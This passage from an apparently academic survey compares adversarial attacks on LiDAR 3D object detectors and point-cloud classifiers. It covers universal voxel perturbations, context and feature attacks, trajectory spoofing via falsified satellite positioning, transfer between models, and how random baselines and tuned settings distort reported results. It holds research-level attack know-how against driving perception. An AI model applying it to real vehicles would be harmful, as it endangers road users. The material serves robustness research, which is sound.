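The two kinds need different remedies. Let *u* be a rule that assigns displacements to the points of a scan, and let *A* be the source detector. To make the rule work in new scenes, an attacker maximises the average loss over *n* training scans $X_j$ with true boxes $G_j$:

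$$\max_{u}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_A\big(X_j + u(X_j),\, G_j\big).$$

A shift that helps the attack in one scan but hurts it in most others lowers this average, so training removes it. But every term uses the same detector, so the objective doesn't discourage shifts that work only on *A*. For example, PointPillars keeps its pillars at the same positions relative to the sensor in every scan, so a rule that exploits those positions could work in every scene and still fail on every other detector.

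To make a perturbation generalise to new detectors, the attacker can add up the losses of several source detectors or attack something that detectors have in common. The second approach needs only one source detector, but the attacker must correctly guess what detectors share.

### One grid of shifts for every scene

The perturbation-voxel attack divides the detector's whole field of view into a grid and learns a shift for each cell. The attacker trains the grid by running a detector on many scans and adjusting the shifts to suppress its detections. For a new scan, the attacker moves each point by the shift of the cell that contains it. This step requires neither gradients nor the objects' locations, whereas PGD needs both for every scan.

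The drawback is that each shift depends on a point's location, regardless of what the point belongs to. The same shift may apply to part of a car in one scan and part of a pedestrian or a wall in the next. Cells that rarely contain an object in the training scans get little useful training. If a cell is large enough to hold a whole car, its shift moves the car without changing its shape. The shape is distorted only when the car spans neighbouring cells with different shifts.

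Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable universal adversarial attack against 3D object detection with latent feature disruption*, also store their perturbation in voxel units. They train it both to suppress the detector's output and to disturb its latent features, the intermediate values that the network computes before it outputs boxes. The attack pushes the outputs of the shallow layers away from their normal values, and a further loss term weakens the most significant features in the backbone, the detector's main feature extractor. Shallow layers are a sensible target because they tend to respond to simple local patterns that many networks need, while deeper layers depend more on how a particular detector forms its boxes.

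The paper's abstract claims superior success rates on several popular detectors and large datasets, but names no detectors and gives no figures. It also describes the perturbation as adaptable to detectors with different point representations. An attacker can apply the grid to any LiDAR detector, because it moves points before the detector processes them, but this doesn't show that the grid harms detectors that played no part in its training. Testing that would require one trained grid, several target detectors and, for comparison, a grid of random shifts with the same cell size. The random grid is essential because shifting neighbouring blocks by different amounts breaks surfaces where the blocks meet, even if the shifts aren't optimised.

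### Attacking what detectors share

Long and colleagues (2025) designed the attack that Chandorkar and colleagues used to suppress important features and amplify the others. According to Chandorkar and colleagues, Long and colleagues blamed the poor transfer of white-box attacks on their dependence on network structure, and argued that an attack on features depends less on the structure of one detector.

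The comparison by Chandorkar and colleagues did not test transfer, so it doesn't settle that argument. Even with white-box access, the attack did only modest damage to car detection on nuScenes. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, AP fell by between 19.4% (PillarNeSt) and 41.9% (CenterPoint). CenterPoint's loss rose to 85.8% when the attacker moved points to lower the detector's confidence. A feature-level attack may be weaker on the source detector but transfer better, and only a test across detectors could show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

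Detectors may also share a reliance on an object's surroundings. *Contextual Attribution Maps-Guided Transferable Adversarial Attack for 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes an experiment that deleted objects from scans but left their surroundings in place. The detectors still reported boxes in the empty space. One likely clue is the object's shadow, the gap in the scan where the object blocked the laser beams from reaching the ground behind it.

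The attack therefore leaves the object alone and moves points near it. It enlarges the object's true box, divides the space between the two boxes into *n* regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the detection:

$$v_j = \sum_{A} \frac{a!\,(n-1-a)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[D(A \cup r_j) - D(A)\big].$$

Here *A* runs over all sets of other regions, *a* is the number of regions in *A*, and *D*(*A*) is the detector's result when it receives only the regions in *A* as context. Up to a constant factor, this is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among the members of a team. The attack then perturbs only the regions with the highest values.

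The abstract reports a success rate of 83% on KITTI and a transfer success rate of at least 50% on each of four detectors, which it attributes to their heavy reliance on context. It doesn't define success or give a success rate for moving the same regions randomly, so the 50% is hard to interpret. The deletion experiment is more informative because it points to a weakness that doesn't depend on any one detector's gradients.

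### Errors in the vehicle's trajectory

*Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) introduced an attack called FLAT and reported fuller transfer results. A car moves while its LiDAR sensor completes a full turn, or sweep, which distorts the point cloud. At 30 m/s, a car whose sensor turns 20 times a second moves 1.5 m during each sweep. The car's software corrects the distortion by estimating where the sensor was when it recorded each group of points. The estimate relies partly on satellite positioning, which an attacker can falsify by transmitting fake signals. FLAT perturbs the estimated trajectory so that the software moves the points to the wrong places.

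Suppose a sweep consists of *m* packets of points, $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and $T_i$ is the transformation that corrects packet *i*. The corrected cloud is

$$X(T) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{m} T_i P_i .$$

This is a differentiable function of the transformations, so the attacker can run PGD on them instead of on the points. The experiments divide each sweep into 100 packets. Each packet covers 3.6° and is about 1.3 m wide at 20 m, so the attack cuts a car at that distance into a few vertical slices and moves each slice as a unit.

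The budget is 10 cm for translation and 0.01 radians for rotation. Rotating a packet by 0.01 radians moves a point 30 m away by 30 cm, so the rotation limit allows distant points to move farther than the translation limit does.

The source model is PointRCNN and the target is PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars that also receives a map of the space the beams passed through. Both were trained on nuScenes. The table shows each detector's score under attack as a percentage of its clean score. The score is AP on easy cars for PointRCNN and mAP over ten classes for PointPillar++. The attack used the loss that worked best on PointRCNN.

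| Trajectory error | PointRCNN, random noise | PointRCNN, optimised | PointPillar++, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 35.8 | 24.7 | 58.2 |
| Smooth translation | not tested | 26.4 | 58.5 |
| Rotation | 25.9 | 5.0 | 46.3 |
| Translation and rotation | 11.9 | 0.4 | 41.8 |

The combined attack lowers the target's mAP from 35.4 to 14.8, but some of this drop may not depend on the source model. On PointRCNN, random errors in the trajectory cause 78% to 88% as much damage as optimised ones. The random errors have a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit, so they are at least as large on average as the optimised errors. The paper gives no random baseline for PointPillar++. If random errors had a similar effect there, most of the drop in mAP could be achieved without a source model.

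The effect of a perturbation depends on how the points move as well as how far. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm left PointRCNN with 63.4% of its AP when it shifted every point independently, but only 35.8% when it shifted whole packets. Independent errors partly cancel among neighbouring points, whereas shifting a packet displaces a whole slice of the car. This may be why FLAT's translations left PointPillar++ with 58.2%, while the movements that Zhang and colleagues computed on PointRCNN left PointPillars with 81.29%, though the datasets and detectors also differ.

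Scoring exaggerates some of the damage to PointRCNN. If the attack moves an entire car by 10 cm along each axis and the detector fits its box exactly around the shifted points, the IoU with the true box is only 0.76 for a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high. A small additional error then takes it below the threshold of 0.7. The nuScenes metric used for PointPillar++ allows larger position errors, and this shift, 17 cm in total, is well within even its strictest limit of 0.5 m. The target's losses must therefore come mainly from missed objects, lower confidence and false boxes, which are more serious failures.

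The results by class provide little evidence that the optimisation itself transferred. The attacker optimised the perturbation against a car detector, yet PointPillar++ kept 56% of its AP for cars under the combined attack, compared with 51% for trucks, 41% for buses and 28% for pedestrians. The paper presents this as transfer across categories, but general damage to the scan would produce the same pattern, with small objects losing the most AP because they have few points.

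An attack that optimises the wrong loss can do less damage than random noise. When the loss was the error in PointRCNN's final box refinement, the detector still scored 26.03 AP on easy cars under the combined attack, compared with 5.66 under random noise. AP beyond 30 m did not fall, so the gradient probably did not move the points in many scans.

FLAT's claim to work across scenes is based on the format of its perturbation. Scans differ in their number of points, but every sweep in the experiments has the same number of packets, so an attacker can apply one trajectory error to any sweep. The paper's main results include no test of how well an error computed for one sweep works on another.

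The smooth version matters most for a real attack. Without smoothing, the estimated position might have to jump by 20 cm between packets, which a real sensor turning 20 times a second would record half a millisecond apart. The smooth version makes the error a cubic function of time and is almost as effective against both detectors. However, the experiments stretch each sweep to half a second, ten times its real length, because nuScenes provides labels only twice a second. A real attacker would have to produce the same curve in a tenth of the time.

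### Two ways to improve transfer between classifiers

Researchers have studied transfer more closely in networks that classify single objects than in detectors. *AdvPC* (2019) claimed to present the first point-cloud perturbations designed to transfer between networks. It attacks an object together with a copy produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and reconstructs it.

He, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*, instead require parts of a perturbation to work on their own. At each step, the attack randomly assigns every coordinate of the perturbation Δ to one of two parts:

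$$\Delta = \Gamma \odot \Delta + (1-\Gamma)\odot \Delta,$$

where Γ is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The attack then optimises the whole perturbation and both parts together.

A simple approximation shows why this might help. Suppose the source network scores the correct class above the alternative by a margin *m*, and the perturbation reduces that margin by *s*, with each half contributing about *s*/2. The whole perturbation succeeds if *s* > *m*, but each half succeeds alone only if *s* > 2*m*. If both halves must work, the whole perturbation therefore moves the object well past the source network's decision boundary, which makes it more likely to fool a second network with a slightly different boundary.

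One of the paper's results complicates this explanation. He and colleagues split perturbations from an older attack, GeoA3, into halves, and at least 84% of the halves still fooled the source network. Yet GeoA3 fools other networks only 12.4% of the time, so having parts that fool the source is evidently not enough for a perturbation to transfer. The loss is also puzzling. As printed, it minimises the squared gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, which would pull the object towards the decision boundary, the opposite of the stated aim.

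Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, build on the observation that different classifiers rely on similar parts of an object, such as an aeroplane's nose, wings and tail. Their attack uses gradients to measure how much each feature in a middle layer contributes to the source network's decision. It adds a loss term that weights each feature by its contribution, so that training concentrates on disrupting the important ones. The attack by Long and colleagues uses a similar idea, but this paper reports results across networks.

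Both papers use ModelNet40, a collection of computer-generated objects, and the same four classifiers: PointNet, two versions of PointNet++, and DGCNN, which compares each point with its neighbours. The next table gives the average share of perturbed objects that the target misclassified, at the smaller of two limits on how far points could move. 3D-Adv is an early attack that includes nothing specifically to improve transfer.

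| Source and target | 3D-Adv (%) | *AdvPC* (%) | Splitting (%) | Critical features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 pairs | 12.2 | 30.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 |
| One version of PointNet++ to the other | 19.0 | 41.0 | 57.2 | 78.8 |
| Other networks to DGCNN | 8.0 | 28.3 | 22.9 | 34.3 |
| Other networks to PointNet | 7.9 | 14.9 | 17.5 | 21.7 |

The critical-feature method scores best overall, but much of its advantage comes from attacks on PointNet++. All four methods work poorly against PointNet, and splitting does worse than *AdvPC* against DGCNN.

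The evidence for the feature term is nevertheless strong. With PointNet as the source, attacks using only the ordinary classification loss fooled the two versions of PointNet++ 13.2% and 14.9% of the time, and DGCNN 0.2%. Adding the feature term raised these figures to 72.8%, 81.6% and 37.5%. The test of splitting is less clear, because removing its loss term also removes a term that acts on the whole perturbation. He and colleagues provide better evidence that splitting helps, reporting that transfer was worse when they kept the loss but assigned every coordinate to the same part. Using more than two parts did not help further, and on one target success fell from 61.5% with two parts to 51.1% with three and 50.2% with four.

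The choice of layer strongly affected the critical-feature attack. With DGCNN as the source, the second of four convolutional layers gave the best transfer. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first layer has not yet formed useful features, while the last two are too specific to the source. But they identified the best layer by its success on the target networks. An attacker without access to the target would have to choose a layer using other networks, with no guarantee that it would work well on the target.

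Perturbation size may also explain some of the gains. Every attack in the comparison has the same limit on how far it can move points, but an attack doesn't have to use all of it. Raising the limit from 0.18 to 0.45 barely changed 3D-Adv's average, from 12.2% to 12.6%, while the newer critical-feature attack's average rose from 53.1% to 63.6%. The newer attack probably moves points further, and the main results include no comparison with random movement of the same size.

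Pang and colleagues found higher transfer rates for many targets on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects, than on ModelNet40, and attribute the difference to weaker target networks. Even 3D-Adv reached 27.3% on one ScanObjectNN target, compared with 1.2% on ModelNet40. The success rate counts every misclassified object, including those the target would have misclassified without the attack.

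### From single objects to street scenes

These gains may not carry over to LiDAR detectors, mainly because every classifier in both papers processes points directly. Neither paper tests transfer from points to voxels or pillars, where transfer between detectors is hardest to predict. A perturbation that disrupts PointNet++ features may have a different effect on a detector that averages the points in each voxel.

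The limits on movement are also much larger. Researchers usually scale ModelNet40 objects to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. A car of the size used above fits inside a sphere of radius 2.3 m, so the two limits correspond to about 42 cm and 1.05 m. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 10 cm, which may leave little room for splitting, because splitting works by pushing a perturbation well past the point where it first succeeds.

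The input also differs. Each ModelNet40 object has 1,024 points spread over its whole surface, while a LiDAR sensor records only the side facing it and may return a few dozen points from a distant car. Both attacks move points perpendicular to the surface, a direction that can be calculated exactly from a computer model but not from a sparse scan. A classifier also assigns one label to one isolated object, while a detector may propose many overlapping boxes for the same car, and an attacker must suppress all of them to hide the car. The detector can also use information from the car's surroundings.

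Liu and Hu (2025), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, go further and state that attacks built for simple classifiers do not work directly on scene-based applications, partly because the weights and scores of such applications are hidden. That hinders white-box attacks and many query attacks, but not transfer attacks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation*, apply splitting to traffic objects, which is closer to driving, although recognising an object is still easier than finding it in a street.

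The existing evidence on detectors supports the idea of critical features more than the other, since the tests with removed points suggest that detectors also rely on many of the same parts of an object. One could test this idea by adding the feature term of Pang and colleagues to an attack on PointRCNN, which is built on PointNet++, keeping the 10 cm budget, and comparing the effect on SECOND with that of displacements of the same lengths in random directions.

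## Random, default and optimised attack parameters

The term "optimised parameters" can refer to any of several kinds of attack parameter. One kind is the numbers that make up the perturbation, such as the displacement of each point or the position of each mesh vertex. Some attacks instead train a neural network to produce the displacements, and the network's weights are another kind. The attacker must also choose settings such as the budget, step size, number of steps and loss.

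| Parameters | Random | Default | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | Noise within the budget | For objects, the undeformed starting shape | Displacements or vertices that raise the source model's loss |
| Weights of a generating network | An untrained network | No usual equivalent | A network trained against the source model |
| Attack settings | Values drawn from a range | Values copied from earlier work | The best of several values tried |

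Researchers can optimise an attack's perturbations without tuning its settings. Zhang and colleagues optimised the displacements for every scan, but used 40 steps and a step size of one thirtieth of the budget for every detector. Cheng and colleagues also tuned the step size for each detector. Studies of LiDAR detectors seldom choose settings at random, so the useful comparison is between default and tuned settings.

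### Weak and strong random baselines

*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested perturbations that use no gradients on six detectors: SECOND, PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Part-A² and VoxSeT, another grid-based design. The mildest perturbation moves randomly chosen points in random directions. The next moves randomly chosen points towards the centre, and a stronger one moves outer points towards the centre, because these define an object's outline. The strongest perturbations add or remove points, first at random and then on the outline.

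All six detectors withstood the random directions but failed under changes above that level. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari conclude that the detectors are inherently fragile, since no optimiser had searched for their weaknesses.

Independent random noise is therefore a weak baseline for an attack that moves points. An optimised perturbation might outperform it just by moving many points in a coordinated way, which requires some idea of where the objects are but no access to a detector. FLAT's random trajectory errors, which shifted whole slices of a scan, also did far more damage than independent noise. A stricter baseline would move neighbouring points together in a random direction.

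The choice of baseline matters for objects too. Tu and colleagues report that a random object on a car's roof lowers accuracy only slightly, whereas the plain sphere used by Cheng and colleagues reduced PointPillars' 3D precision by about a quarter.

### A network that generates the perturbation

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional network to produce perturbations. PGD computes new gradients at every step for every scan, but this network needs gradients only during training. Once trained, it produces a perturbation in a single pass, which adds 1.2 to 2.0 ms to the detector's runtime of about 40 ms. Chandorkar and colleagues call the attack gradient-free, which is true only after training. The attack is white-box because training requires the detector's weights.

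The network is inside the detector, just after the step that averages the points in each voxel. On KITTI, this average consists of four numbers, three for position and one for intensity. The network takes these numbers as input and adds a small change to each. The detector then continues as usual, with every voxel in its original place in the grid.

Eight layers expand the four numbers to 32 and reduce them to four again. Each filter covers a single voxel, so the network never combines a voxel with its neighbours. Apart from a normalisation step that uses the whole scan, each change depends only on the voxel's own position and intensity. The network cannot recognise the shape of a car. It can only learn that voxels at a certain place, height and brightness should move in a certain way. This makes it a smoother version of the learned grid of shifts and, like that grid, a universal perturbation.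 (The paper gives the network's size as about 48,000 parameters, but the layers it lists contain only 1,376 filter weights and a few hundred other values.)

During training, the detector's weights stay fixed and the network minimises

$$L = -L_{det} + 3\,L_{intensity} + 10\,L_{bias} + 10\,L_{imbalance}.$$

The first term rewards detection errors. $L_{intensity}$ is the average length of the changes, and despite its name it covers position as well as laser intensity. If $\bar p$ is the mean change over all voxels, then

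$$L_{bias} = \|\bar p\|_2, \qquad L_{imbalance} = \operatorname{std}\big(|\bar p_1|, \dots, |\bar p_D|\big),$$

where *D* is the number of features. The bias term stops the network from simply moving the whole scene away from the true boxes. The imbalance term should stop it from concentrating on one coordinate, but it probably adds little, because it also depends on the mean change, which the bias term already pushes towards zero. Moving half the voxels 10 cm forwards and the other half 10 cm back incurs no penalty from either term.

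Abraha and colleagues trained one network against SECOND on KITTI and another against CenterPoint on nuScenes, each for 20 passes over the training scans. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for SECOND and 0.00005 for CenterPoint. They chose the loss weights empirically, setting the weight on the adversarial part of the loss to 0.5 for SECOND and 0.05 for CenterPoint. For SECOND, they also scaled up the adversarial part by a factor of up to four during training. The paper does not list the values they rejected, so it is unclear how much this tuning helped.

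The next table shows the relative fall in average precision on scans that the networks had not seen in training.

| Detector and dataset | All classes (%) | Cars (%) | Pedestrians (%) | Most affected class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, KITTI | 8.28 | 0.16 | 13.16 | Cyclists, 13.86 |
| CenterPoint, nuScenes | 23.90 | 8.88 | 31.69 | Barriers, 68.35 |

These are the 8% and 24% in the paper's headline result. The paper describes the 23.90% as weighted by class frequency, but the underlying scores match the unweighted average of the ten classes. Barriers account for a third of the loss, which would be about 18% without them.

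The changes are small. For KITTI, Abraha and colleagues capped them at 20 cm, but the average was 0.088% of the size of the point cloud, which they convert to 0.9 to 2.6 cm for objects 10 to 30 m away. For nuScenes, the average was 0.045%, or 0.5 to 1.4 cm. CenterPoint lost about three times as much precision to changes about half the size. Abraha and colleagues attribute this to the ten classes and sparser scans of nuScenes and to the detectors' designs. The training settings also differed, so we cannot separate these causes from the results.

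The study does not compare random and optimised parameters at an equal budget. It tested neither random noise nor an untrained network, and it did not run PGD with the same average movement. The pattern across classes cannot replace this comparison, because small objects occupy few voxels and random noise would probably also harm them most.

Abraha and colleagues also did not test transfer between detectors by applying the network trained on SECOND to CenterPoint, or the reverse. They describe the weaknesses as systemic because both detectors lost precision, but they attacked each one with perturbations made for it. The results do show transfer between scenes, since the test scans were not used in training.

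Testing transfer would take an extra step, because the network changes voxel averages and another detector may use different voxels or none. An experimenter could move every point in a voxel by that voxel's change and give the new cloud to the other detector, which would then re-voxelise the points. SECOND would also have to re-voxelise them if the attacker controlled only the points, and re-voxelisation considerably changed the effect of PGD on SECOND. Even the 8.28% might therefore not hold.

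The attack's effectiveness on SECOND is also surprising, because PGD with a 10 cm budget lowered SECOND's mAP by only 1.4% when Zhang and colleagues kept the old voxels. The attack network may do better than PGD because it changes intensity as well as position. Training a version that changes only position could test this.

Two controls would show what training contributes. One is an untrained network, with its output scaled to the same average size as the trained network's. The other shuffles the trained network's changes among the voxels, which preserves their lengths and directions but not their locations.

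### When a larger budget does not help

In attacks that move points, Zhang and colleagues found that larger budgets generally did more damage, but not in proportion. SECOND lost 8% of its mAP at 5 cm and 29% at 10 cm, so doubling the budget more than tripled the loss. PointPillars lost 67% at 5 cm and 93% at 10 cm, which is close to a total loss. Its loss was about eight times SECOND's at 5 cm and three times at 10 cm.

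The transfer matrix for moved points uses a 10 cm budget, so it cannot show whether PointRCNN would still be the best source at smaller budgets, where most detectors performed similarly under white-box attacks.

The point-removal attack was tested with six amounts, between 0.1% and 2% of the scan. Accuracy fell as the attack removed more points, and the most and least robust detectors differed less than they did when points were moved.

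With added points, by contrast, letting the attack move them further did not always do more damage. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of added points fixed and varied how far each could shift from its starting place, from 5 cm to 1 m. They suggest that with larger limits, the attack moved the points too far from the places that matter most to the detector.

That may describe what happened, but it does not mean that a larger budget is worse for the attacker. Every shift allowed under a 30 cm limit is also allowed under a 1 m limit, so for the detection loss

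$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le 1\ \text{m}} L_{det} \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le 0.3\ \text{m}} L_{det}.$$

An attack that gets weaker as the limit rises has probably failed to find a better perturbation that was available to it. Step size is a likely reason. If the steps grew with the limit, as they did for moved points, each would be 0.17 cm long at a 5 cm limit and 3.3 cm long at 1 m. Long steps can carry a point past a good position. (The loss and mAP can also disagree, so a small reversal in mAP needs no such explanation.)

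An evaluator can allow for this by reporting, at each budget, the strongest attack result found at that budget or any smaller one. This would also remove the odd result that SECOND was more accurate under the ordinary PGD attack at 7 cm than at 0.5 cm.

### Single steps, momentum and PGD

The update rule determines how an attack uses the gradient. The fast gradient method (FGM) calculates the gradient once, on the clean scan, and moves each point the full distance:

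$$p_i' = p_i + \varepsilon\, g_i .$$

The momentum iterative version, MI-FGM, takes many small steps and remembers its earlier directions. In outline,

$$m_i^{t+1} = \mu\, m_i^t + g_i^t, \qquad p_i^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(p_i^t + \alpha\,\frac{m_i^{t+1}}{\|m_i^{t+1}\|}\right),$$

where μ sets how much of the earlier direction survives. If the gradient points left at one step and right at the next, the two partly cancel, while a direction that recurs at every step builds up. PGD has no such memory, but it does start from random displacements.

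Zhang and colleagues compared the three rules at 10 cm in white-box attacks and in two of their transfer tests. The table gives the average mAP ratio over the eight detectors.

| Attack | FGM (%) | MI-FGM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 70.01 | 54.99 | 47.29 |
| Transfer from a segmentation network | 66.95 | 51.77 | 57.46 |
| Transfer from Waymo-trained detectors to KITTI | 79.46 | 68.24 | 64.45 |

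PGD is the strongest rule in white-box attacks, but when the perturbation comes from the segmentation network, MI-FGM beats PGD on all eight detectors, by between 3.4 and 9.5 points.

PGD's white-box lead is less consistent. More than half of it comes from PointPillars, which keeps 39.55% of its mAP under MI-FGM and 7.28% under PGD. MI-FGM is the stronger attack on PDV and PV-RCNN. Even single-step FGM is slightly stronger than PGD on PDV, which keeps 59.35% of its mAP under FGM and 61.61% under PGD.

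PGD also leads by 12 to 16 points on SECOND, Voxel R-CNN and Part-A², perhaps because of its random start. Points in the same voxel share a gradient, so without a random start they move together until one leaves the voxel. Random displacements spread them out, so they can cross the voxel's boundaries at different times. The segmentation network has no voxels, so PGD would lose this advantage there. The advantage could persist in the Waymo test, where each source detector probably had the same design as its target. PGD does best in that test on six of the eight detectors, with its largest lead on SECOND (84.03% against 98.20%).

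The choice of rule matters little at small budgets. On SECOND, with the direction reversed, the mAP ratios at 3 cm are 96.78% for FGM, 96.75% for MI-FGM and 95.12% for PGD, but at 10 cm PGD leads by almost 12 points.

Zhang and colleagues used only PGD for their eight-by-eight matrix of moved points, so the matrix may underestimate how well perturbations can transfer. The segmentation network's MI-FGM perturbation leaves SECOND with 41.92% of its mAP, compared with 49.77% for the best source in the matrix.

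The evidence for MI-FGM comes from a single source network, and the comparison does not include each rule's effect on that network. MI-FGM might be the stronger attack on that network, and it might also move points further. Forty full steps in a straight line would take a point past the budget, but a path that keeps changing direction can end well short of it. Momentum straightens the path, so more points may reach the budget. The paper's table of perturbation sizes covers only PGD, so it doesn't show whether MI-FGM moves points further.

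Chandorkar and colleagues did not test these older rules, arguing that a detector's encoder often filters out the point-by-point noise the rules produce. This argument applies much better to SECOND than to PointPillars, whose encoding makes the same point movements more damaging.

### Default and tuned settings for rooftop objects

Cheng and colleagues come closest to comparing unoptimised, default and tuned versions of one attack. Their default is the method of Tu and colleagues with its original settings, which uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size, with the same learning rate for every detector. Their own version uses plain gradient descent, a different loss and a step size chosen for each detector. The table gives the white-box ASR on KITTI, defined as the relative fall in 3D precision.

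| Detector | Plain sphere (%) | Default settings (%) | Tuned settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.29 | 36.25 | 44.26 |
| PointRCNN | 15.34 | 22.35 | 37.30 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50 | 6.99 | 30.69 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16 | 21.47 | 29.83 |
| SECOND | 9.62 | 12.66 | 17.15 |
| Average | 16.8 | 19.9 | 31.8 |

Optimising the mesh adds only three points to the average effect of the sphere with default settings, but 15 with tuned settings. On PV-RCNN, the default attack makes the object much less harmful than the sphere it started from. A researcher who tried only the default settings could have concluded that PV-RCNN resists rooftop objects.

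Several settings changed at once, so the table doesn't show which of them helped. In a separate comparison, Cheng and colleagues varied the step size or learning rate of both gradient descent and Adam, and gradient descent did as well or better. No single default step size would have suited all five detectors. PointRCNN was easiest to attack with large steps, while SECOND and Voxel R-CNN needed small ones. PointPillars was most vulnerable at an intermediate size, and PV-RCNN was largely insensitive to step size. They chose steps of 0.05 for PointRCNN, 0.005 for PointPillars and 0.0005 for the other three.

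In the CARLA simulator, the tuned meshes lost most of their advantage over the sphere. Averaged over the four detectors other than PointPillars, the tuned meshes beat the sphere by 2.9 points, while the default meshes did 4.7 points worse than the sphere.

The starting mesh is also an attack parameter. Cheng and colleagues tried spheres with 12, 42, 162 and 642 vertices and chose 162, after finding that the effect of adding vertices depended on the detector. Larger spheres generally strengthened the attack, especially on PointPillars, while PointRCNN was the least sensitive to size. They kept the radius at 0.7 m to make the object physically plausible.

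They also compared losses designed to shift the box, lower its class score or do both. The choice of loss mattered most for PointRCNN, where white-box ASR ranged from 23.59% to 38.36%. For Voxel R-CNN, it stayed between 29.79% and 30.63%. Lowering the class score generally worked better than shifting the box.

### Tuning on the source

Cheng and colleagues tested no meshes made with default settings for transfer, so we cannot tell from their results whether tuning the settings as a whole improved it. But their transfer tests include four meshes computed on PointRCNN, which differ in the loss and in the detector stage where the attacker applied it. One loss multiplies the predicted box's overlap with the true box by the class probability, and the other uses the logit, the raw class score before the detector converts it to a probability.

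| Loss | Stage | ASR on PointRCNN (%) | PointPillars (%) | Voxel R-CNN (%) | SECOND (%) | Average of the three targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | first | 38.36 | 49.40 | 9.53 | 9.68 | 22.9 |
| Logit | second | 37.30 | 42.72 | 15.78 | 21.06 | 26.5 |
| Probability | second | 35.22 | 57.32 | 15.97 | 26.66 | 33.3 |
| Logit | first | 32.21 | 47.62 | 16.44 | 24.94 | 29.7 |

The two meshes that work best on PointRCNN have the lowest averages on the other detectors. The first mesh scores three points higher than the third on PointRCNN but about ten points lower on the other detectors. With only four meshes, this could be chance, since transfer varied widely even between the two copies of one detector that Tu and colleagues tested.

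The logit is one setting that researchers borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, where it improves transfer, partly because its gradient doesn't fade when the model is almost certain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help with LiDAR detectors. In the table, however, it helps against SECOND and Voxel R-CNN at the first stage and hurts at the second, so its effect seems to depend on where the attacker applies it.

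A simple model shows how a better attack on the source can be a worse attack on the target. Suppose the source's gradient is $s + r_A$ and the target's is $s + r_B$, where *s* is the direction they share and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are particular to each. Suppose also that the three are at right angles and have length 1. The strongest small movement against the source follows its whole gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{s + r_A}{\|s + r_A\|} = \varepsilon\,\frac{s + r_A}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

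Following the source exactly raises the source's loss by 1.41ε and the target's by only 0.71ε, while moving along *s* alone would raise both by ε. The increase is therefore 41% larger on the source and 29% smaller on the target, because part of the limited movement goes towards a weakness that only the source has.

This is overfitting to the source rather than to the training scans, so adding more scans would not remove $r_A$ if that direction works in every scene. Momentum might reduce $r_A$ because it averages over steps. If $r_A$ changes as the points move while *s* stays much the same, averaging preserves *s* and cancels some of $r_A$. That would explain why MI-FGM transfers better from the segmentation network, although greater movement could also explain it.

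Optimisation doesn't always reduce transfer. Replacing FGM's single step with PGD's 40 steps lowers the average mAP ratio by 22.7 points in white-box attacks, by 15.0 points in transfer from Waymo and by 9.5 points in transfer from segmentation. The extra steps strengthen the attack in all three cases, but less when the target detector wasn't used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues tested only one step and 40, but a study could look for overfitting by recording the accuracy of the source and the target every few steps. If the target's accuracy began to recover while the source's was still falling, further optimisation would make transfer worse.

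Choosing attack settings by their effect on the source detector can overfit in the same way, even if each perturbation is fairly general. Suppose one setting causes a 25-point drop on the source, with 20 points due to weaknesses shared with the target, and another causes a 30-point drop, with only 12 points due to shared weaknesses. An attacker would choose the second setting, although the first would work better on the target. The more settings an attacker tries, the more likely it is that the best one relies on something specific to the source. Selecting settings on several detectors and testing them on one not used for selection would reduce this risk.

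### Budgets that only look equal

Two attacks with the same perturbation limit can still move points by different amounts. If both can move points up to 10 cm, one might move them 9 cm on average and the other 3 cm. The same problem applies to adversarial objects. In the white-box results of Cheng and colleagues, an object's size, smoothness and distance from its starting shape had no clear relationship with ASR. Volume, smoothness and total deformation also had no consistent effect on transfer in 3D, but a larger area seen from above was clearly linked to better transfer in the bird's-eye view.

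Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend increasing that area during optimisation. But a loss or step size that happens to produce wider meshes may appear to improve transfer only because of the meshes' size.

A fair comparison of random, default and optimised parameters would therefore match both the average size of the perturbations and their size limit. Attacks that move points would move the same points, with the same distribution of distances. Attacks that add objects would use objects with the same area seen from above, placed at the same position on the car. The scans, scoring rules and target detectors would also stay fixed, and every perturbed scan would be re-voxelised.

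Each attack should also get the same amount of computation and the same number of parameter trials. If one method gets 40 gradient calculations per scan and another gets one, the difference in their results reflects computing time as well as the update rule. If researchers try ten step sizes for their own attack and one for the older method, some of the difference comes from the search. They should choose among the trials without using the test scans or the target detector.

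Most of this comparison already exists for rooftop objects. With Voxel R-CNN as the source, ASR on the source rises from 11.16% for the sphere to 21.47% for the mesh with default settings and 29.83% for the mesh with tuned settings. On the other four detectors, the sphere averages 18.2% and the tuned mesh averages 16.3%. The figure for the default mesh on those four detectors is missing. Cheng and colleagues have already made that mesh, so measuring its effect would only require running the detectors on scans that contain it.

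## Black-box attacks that use no source model

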